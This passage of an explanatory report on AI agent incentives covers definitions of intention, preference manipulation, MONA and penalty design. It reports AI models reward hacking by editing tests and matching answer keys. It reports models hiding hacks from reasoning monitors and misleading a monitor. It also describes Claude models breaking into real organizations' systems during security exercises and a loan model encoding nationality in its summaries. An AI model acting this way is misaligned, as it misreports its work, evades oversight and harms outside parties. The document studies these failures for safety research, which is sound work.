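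Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a more basic problem in the last part of the definition. A recommendation system might earn 1 point when a user watches because he likes the video, and 8 when he falls asleep with the app running and it plays videos all night. The system can't influence whether he falls asleep. But the night of videos is the best possible result, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the system intends that result and does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations bring about.

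Ward and colleagues correct this by asking about results in particular circumstances. They look for the smallest set of results and circumstances such that, if those results were guaranteed in those circumstances, some alternative would be just as good for the agent. For example, recommending nothing would be just as good if users who are awake were guaranteed to watch anyway, so the system intends them to watch. Guaranteeing the same for sleeping users makes no difference, because they "watch" whatever the system does. On this definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what its action causes in its own model of the world.

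The corrected definition covers harm used as a means fairly well. Under this definition, a robot that fetches coffee intends every necessary step, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off on the way. But the correction doesn't solve the problem of how to divide events, and it still excludes side effects, even those the agent knows will happen. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under the definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers sometimes call such side effects indirectly intended, and a designer who wants to penalize these effects needs another rule.

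These definitions also help with deviant causal chains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that Davidson's climber, who is so unnerved that he loses his grip, has no alternative at that moment and so does not let go intentionally. Neither paper discusses the gunman whose shot stampedes the pigs. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, whether he intentionally caused the victim's death seems to depend on whether his own model of the world includes the pigs. If it doesn't, a miss in that model leaves the victim alive, so he did not intentionally cause the death.

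Ward and colleagues also proved that an agent can intend a result only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that result to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues use the same test for incentives. An agent that actually maximizes a path-specific objective therefore doesn't intend to change the delicate variable, though it may still change it.

Ward and colleagues test for a system's intentions without examining its internals. They guarantee a result and see whether the system's behavior changes. They tried this with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

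The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. But GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive.

### Changing what people want

Some agents can get a better score by changing the person who gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one a system shows him scores −100 by his current standards, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. Showing him one at each of three steps therefore gains the system 100 points in total, so it will convert him if it maximizes his total satisfaction,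 with each step judged by his standards at the time.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would be a bad rule if he started out as a conspiracy theorist. The system would then keep him believing in conspiracies, and would bring him back to those beliefs if he ever changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with another approach, which judges each step by the preferences a person would have had if the system had done nothing. This approach accounts for changes of mind that would have happened anyway, but doesn't reward the system for causing others. The system may still change what people want. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants badly to be a poet but never tries, and would hate it if he did. If the system did nothing, he would go on wanting it, so a system that serves that preference will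 talk him into becoming a poet, and he will be miserable. His preferences change as a side effect of getting what he wanted, even though the system had no incentive to change them.

A stricter rule requires that people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. They also propose allowing influence if the person would prefer the system's policy to inaction under every set of preferences he could come to have. In Bob's case, this rule also permits only inaction. Each of the eight objectives they compare either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use.

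One reason is that the numbers don't determine whether influence is welcome. If the system introduced Bob to exercise instead of conspiracy theories, he might dislike it at first and love it later, and the numbers could be the same, yet many of us would call that help. So somebody has to decide which influence is legitimate before the calculation starts.

### What the designer has to get right

The guarantee that an agent has no incentive to use something holds only for the causal diagram the designer drew. Suppose she marks users' tastes as delicate but leaves out loneliness, and lonely users click more. Recommendations can still raise clicks by making users lonelier, and training will reward the system for doing so. Herlau's method has a similar gap, because it can't assign an agent blame for a kind of damage that the causal model omits.

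If the default policy that the designer trusts already manipulates people a little, the score will count the effects of that manipulation as natural. Doing nothing is a more neutral baseline in some cases, but not for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

A separate penalty for side effects is easy to add in the forest example, because everyone agrees that a fire is bad. But people's tastes are delicate because the designer can't say which changes to them are bad. She could penalize every change, but then the agent would seldom do anything. I think the most serious limitation of path-specific objectives is that they don't protect the delicate variable from accidental damage, because they avoid specifying what we want for it.

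Even a designer who has chosen the right variable must be able to observe it, which is hard if the variable is somebody's beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in people's beliefs and behavior separately from how often a model uses manipulative techniques. This separation is useful because a model may try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds by honest means. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, but they did not train models to avoid manipulation.

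### Trials with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives only in small simulations, and Herlau's experiment used the toy forest. Researchers have since tried related ideas on language models. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates how strongly one part of a text directly affects a later part, excluding influence that passes through the part in between. The training reward combines this estimate with accuracy. The calculation resembles a path-specific effect, but its purpose is to make reasoning more coherent, not to protect anything delicate.

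A method in Yang and Yeung (2026), *Resist and Update*, is closer in spirit. A language model may change its answer because a user has given it evidence, which is a good reason, or because the user is pressuring it, which is not. Without retraining, the method ties the model's report to the one it would have given in a version of the conversation with the pressure neutralized, while still letting it respond to evidence. A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted pressure phrased in new ways, but it almost stopped responding to evidence. The designer of the refund assistant faced a similar difficulty when honest reports and lies both worked through the employee's belief.

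*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes far more causal paths from the agent's objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for an early action if it leads to reward later. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the future. The agent therefore has no incentive to control later states or rewards, and the designer doesn't have to specify which of them are delicate.

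They tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, with simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to reveal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Its decisions got worse when the researchers changed only the nationality on the form. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

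MONA has its own drawbacks. An agent will not learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why the plan's early steps are useful. The method also doesn't help with a bad act that is rewarded within a single step. For example, a false refund claim could be rewarded immediately unless the overseer recognized the lie.

The approval must also not depend on what happens next. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the result a frozen copy of the decision-maker reached from each summary. The model soon went back to hinting at nationality, because its hints once again led to better results.

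## Training agents on results when the route is partly hidden

An overseer can mark down a false refund claim only if she can tell that it is false. Reading every word the assistant wrote may not be enough, because an honest report of damaged goods and a false one can be identical. A score on the whole trajectory can penalize lying, but whoever calculates it usually lacks evidence about part of what happened.

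If the grader sees the same evidence on two routes, any scoring rule based on that evidence gives them the same score, just as a score on final states can't separate routes that end in the same state. This time the designer can't solve the problem with a finer description. Even if she writes "false report of damage: −4" into the reward, the grader still has to guess whether the report was false. The grader needs more evidence, such as a photograph of the goods, and in practice will get it only some of the time.

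### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an honest route succeeds 60% of the time and an improper one 95% of the time. Success earns 1 point. An inspector catches the improper route 20% of the time, whether or not it succeeded, and then subtracts a penalty P.

- The honest route averages 0.6.
- The improper route averages 0.95 − 0.2P.

Honesty pays better only if 0.95 − 0.2P is less than 0.6, which means that P must be greater than 0.35 / 0.2 = 1.75. A penalty of 1, which merely cancels the reward, would leave the improper route ahead by 0.75 to 0.6. In general, the penalty has to exceed the advantage of the improper route divided by the chance of catching it:

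| Chance of catching the improper route | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 1.75 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 1% | 35 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough |

A penalty of 1,000 would work if the inspector never accused an honest agent. But suppose she wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. The honest route then averages 0.6 − 0.05P, and the penalty P must exceed 0.35 / 0.15, or about 2.33, for honesty to score better than cheating. If P exceeds 12, the honest route averages less than zero, and an agent that can decline the task for a score of zero will do so. With this rate of false alarms, an inspector who catches fewer than about 8% of improper runs can't make honesty the best choice, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating also makes declining the task better than doing it honestly.

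The chance of catching the agent can also change during training. With a penalty of 2, the improper route scores 0.55 on average, less than honesty does. If the agent comes across a version of the route that halves the inspector's chance of catching it, the average rises to 0.75. Training makes improper attempts that leave less evidence more common because they score better on average, even if the agent never sets out to hide anything.

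### Tasks with checkable results

Developers train language-model agents partly on tasks whose results a program can check. A math problem has a known answer, a programming task comes with tests that the code must pass, and a security exercise hides a piece of text for the agent to find. The model attempts each task several times. In one common method, each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the contents of an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for that task and less likely if it scored below. If three attempts in eight pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass is 0.625 above it and each failure is 0.375 below.

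Credit goes to every step of the attempt, including those that did not help and those the agent should never have taken. If one of the three successful attempts passed because the agent edited the tests, it gets as much credit as the two that solved the problem. Editing the tests in this way is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

The frequency of reward hacking varies widely between tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 reward hacked in about 30% of attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in less than 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because the model could read the scoring code in the first set.

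In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published comparable figures from its own training in an assessment of several security incidents. It used a language model to flag training runs in which Claude recognized a constraint, justified ignoring it and then violated it. The flagged share ranged from 1.7% to 4.1%, depending on the model and the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged runs of Claude Mythos 5, the model's excuse was that the tests would not check for the violation. For example, it reasoned that force-quitting a program was technically a violation, but that the grading depended only on the final state of the files. In another 15.5%, it guessed at the answer key. In one case, it concluded that the correct answer to a problem was 7 but gave 6, because it thought 6 was probably the answer in the key.

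These percentages measure reward hacking only roughly, because they include runs in which the model justified giving up (18.6% of those flagged) and probably miss many shortcuts that it took without writing down a justification. Reward hacking should be easier to measure on tasks with no honest solution, since any success is suspect. But even for these tasks, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two earlier models first gave the wrong figures, which the company later corrected.

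### Grading the steps

If a check on the result lets shortcuts through, an obvious alternative is to grade the steps. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on grade-school math. Models rewarded for correct answers got about as many problems right as models rewarded for correct steps, and their training required fewer human labels. But to reason correctly as well, models needed either feedback on their steps or a learned grader that imitated such feedback. With this kind of training, 3.4% of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14% for the best earlier system.

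*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. It compared graders that had to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

Neither study examined whether a step was permissible, and a grader who has learned to spot bad algebra would not flag a well-argued lie to a shop.

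MONA, the method that made a language model stop hinting at loan applicants' nationality, replaces credit for later results with an overseer's approval of each step. Suppose the refund assistant can send a message that confuses an employee about which order she is looking at. The message raises a later claim's chance of success from 60% to 95% but carries a time penalty of 0.05 points. Ordinary training credits the message with 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no reason for the message gives it no credit, so it scores −0.05 and training discourages it.

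The overseer didn't have to detect any wrongdoing. A designer who relies on penalties can't punish a trick that nobody understands, but under MONA such a trick earns no reward. Reward hacking within a single step remains possible, but Farquhar and colleagues think it is easier to deal with than the kind spread over many steps.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a grader can learn a lot about the route from this text. Google accidentally penalized shortcuts planned in this reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes there.

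Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the training run. Over the same run, features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this and concluded that the penalty was working.

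We can combine these figures if we treat the features as a rough count of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the penalty mostly changed the model's wording.

This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. We would also expect this direction from how the penalty was calculated, since the model could avoid losing points by either giving up the shortcut or no longer mentioning it, and only giving it up would reduce its reward.

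Cheng adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. A grader who relies on written reasoning therefore has to consider how easily the model could have written different reasoning.

### The right goal, recklessly pursued

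The incidents Anthropic assessed took place during security exercises in which Claude models had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and in four incidents the models gained access to real organizations' systems. As Anthropic had explained in July, the exercises prescribed no method. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in bounds.

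Anthropic objected to how the models pursued the goal, not to the goal itself. It had set that goal, and the models never abandoned it for another. They recklessly kept working on the task even when this could hurt someone, and their reasoning was biased because they tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. A score for retrieving the text would not reflect either fault.

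The models had all attacked outside systems, but their faults also differed. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then stopped when it realized its mistake.

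To find out how much these beliefs mattered, Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had looked the best of the three, continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The researchers were testing what each model would have done had it known more, which they couldn't learn from the record of a single run.

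Seeing more of the route did not always help the monitors, either. One monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning as well as its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But with the research model, the monitor found nothing suspicious in the actions alone, and flagged the run only because the model had written that it was doing harm.

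Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had first expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true. That makes the results hard to interpret, because we might well excuse someone who breaks into a building she correctly believes to be a film set. But a model should not act on such a belief if it can't reliably tell simulations from real situations.

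### The case for rewarding results

Developers keep using scores for results, despite how much they miss, partly because people who judge a process can be wrong. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from whether it won or lost, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. A teacher who graded each move by her own understanding of Go might have trained AlphaGo never to play that move.

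A penalty for suspected cheating can lead an agent to abandon an honest method that works better. Suppose an unfamiliar method succeeds 80% of the time, and an inspector mistakes it for cheating 20% of the time. If success earns 1 point and the penalty is 2, the method averages 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the agent will drop it in favor of the familiar method that averages 0.6. Results get worse, and nobody finds out, because the agent no longer tries the better method.

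Judges of process can also be persuaded by the agent they are judging, as the monitor was by Mythos 5. The agent's justifications have no effect on a test that runs the code and compares the output with the right answer.

Developers also have to consider what users want. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of tasks that were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle. The model earned a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. This is a clever way around the problem of evidence, because an agent that "succeeds" at such a task must have cheated. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without. The two versions did about equally well on tests of alignment, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier. Employees found the version trained without the tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released that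 version. It was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions, which may explain some of its appeal.

Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the half-trained model averaged about 5.2, the version with the added tasks 2.8, and the released model 4.1. Anthropic also no longer believes the tasks were particularly to blame for the laziness.

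The case for rewarding results is strongest when we grade steps only to get better results. If graders reject good proofs because they look odd, we can compare the answers and see that the grading has failed. But the refund customer would object to lying even if it worked. If lies succeed 95% of the time and honest claims 60%, her objection still stands, and she just needs to be more careful about how she trains her assistant.

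Restrictions on the route also don't require anyone to understand every step. The rules of Go allowed AlphaGo's strange move whether or not an expert could see the point of it. A customer can forbid lies and break-ins and still leave the assistant free to find honest methods that she would never have thought of. MONA allows less of this freedom, because its overseer has to see the value of a step before the agent gets credit for it. Narrow rules leave more room for unexpected methods, but somebody still has to notice when the assistant breaks them. Tests of results also miss things. The answer key that Mythos 5 tried to match would have rewarded it for giving an answer that it thought was wrong.

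### What the trained agent comes to care about

The penalty calculation treats an agent as maximizing its score. Training is less exact, because it strengthens whatever the agent was doing when it scored well, and different motives can produce the same behavior. Suppose one assistant avoids lying, and another avoids lying only when somebody might check. If the overseer catches every lie during training, both get the same scores, but they will behave differently with a customer who never checks.

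Some AI safety researchers argue that almost all rewards now in use favor the second assistant. They call a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Such a reward can punish only the lies that somebody detects. Whenever an undetected lie increases the reward, training moves an honest agent a little closer to caring only about whether its lies are detected.

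The same researchers think humans escape this because our reward signals respond to our thoughts. A person who realizes an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased then, though only her thoughts have changed. She can also feel bad about harming a stranger who will never find out. Two routes may therefore leave the same evidence for everyone else and still feel different to the person who knows which one she took.

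A designer could try to copy this by reading an agent's internal activity and making the reward depend on it. The argument about identical evidence would then no longer apply, as long as an assistant that knows it is lying differs internally from one telling the truth. But Google's accident shows that when training penalizes what a grader sees of a model's thoughts, the model may keep the habit and change the thoughts, or at least the part the grader can see.

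The researchers propose that people largely avoid this because the part of the brain that recognizes others' feelings learns mainly when other people are present, and stops adjusting when they are not. So we don't unlearn our concern for absent friends, even when cheating them would benefit us. This is a sketch of how the brain might work, and nobody has yet turned it into a reward for an artificial agent. Its supporters also admit that an agent whose values stop adjusting too early may keep the wrong ones.

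An agent's values can also depart from its reward in the opposite direction. Many people refuse an addictive drug although they expect it to feel wonderful, and some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Both groups act on learned values against the reward signal their brains would give them, and the alcoholics also change that signal. We usually admire this in people, but a designer might not admire it in an agent whose reward she had written carefully. Because an agent could act against its reward in this way, even a reward that perfectly expressed the customer's objection to lying would not guarantee an assistant that shared it.

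Evidence from current models suggests that what a model learns on some tasks affects its behavior on others. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a simulated security exercise with no honest solution. This version attacked an outside company's simulated systems in 38% of runs, while eight other Claude models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did. The biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident doesn't seem to have such a simple source, and Anthropic found no single cause for it. Milder forms of it appeared during that model's training, but they did not become more common as training went on, as they should have if the rewards had consistently encouraged them.

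Researchers also changed what another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, believed about its oversight and its grader's ability, and found that these beliefs influenced whether it gamed its tasks. The assistant that fears detection would behave this way, but that doesn't show that the model cares only about detection, since people who dislike cheating also cheat less when watched.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which its researchers have tested on several models and training methods. With the refund assistant, we might use it to learn whether honesty became more common because lies lost points or because honest claims happened to go along with something else that scored well. In the second case, the honesty could disappear as soon as the assistant could get the same score without it.
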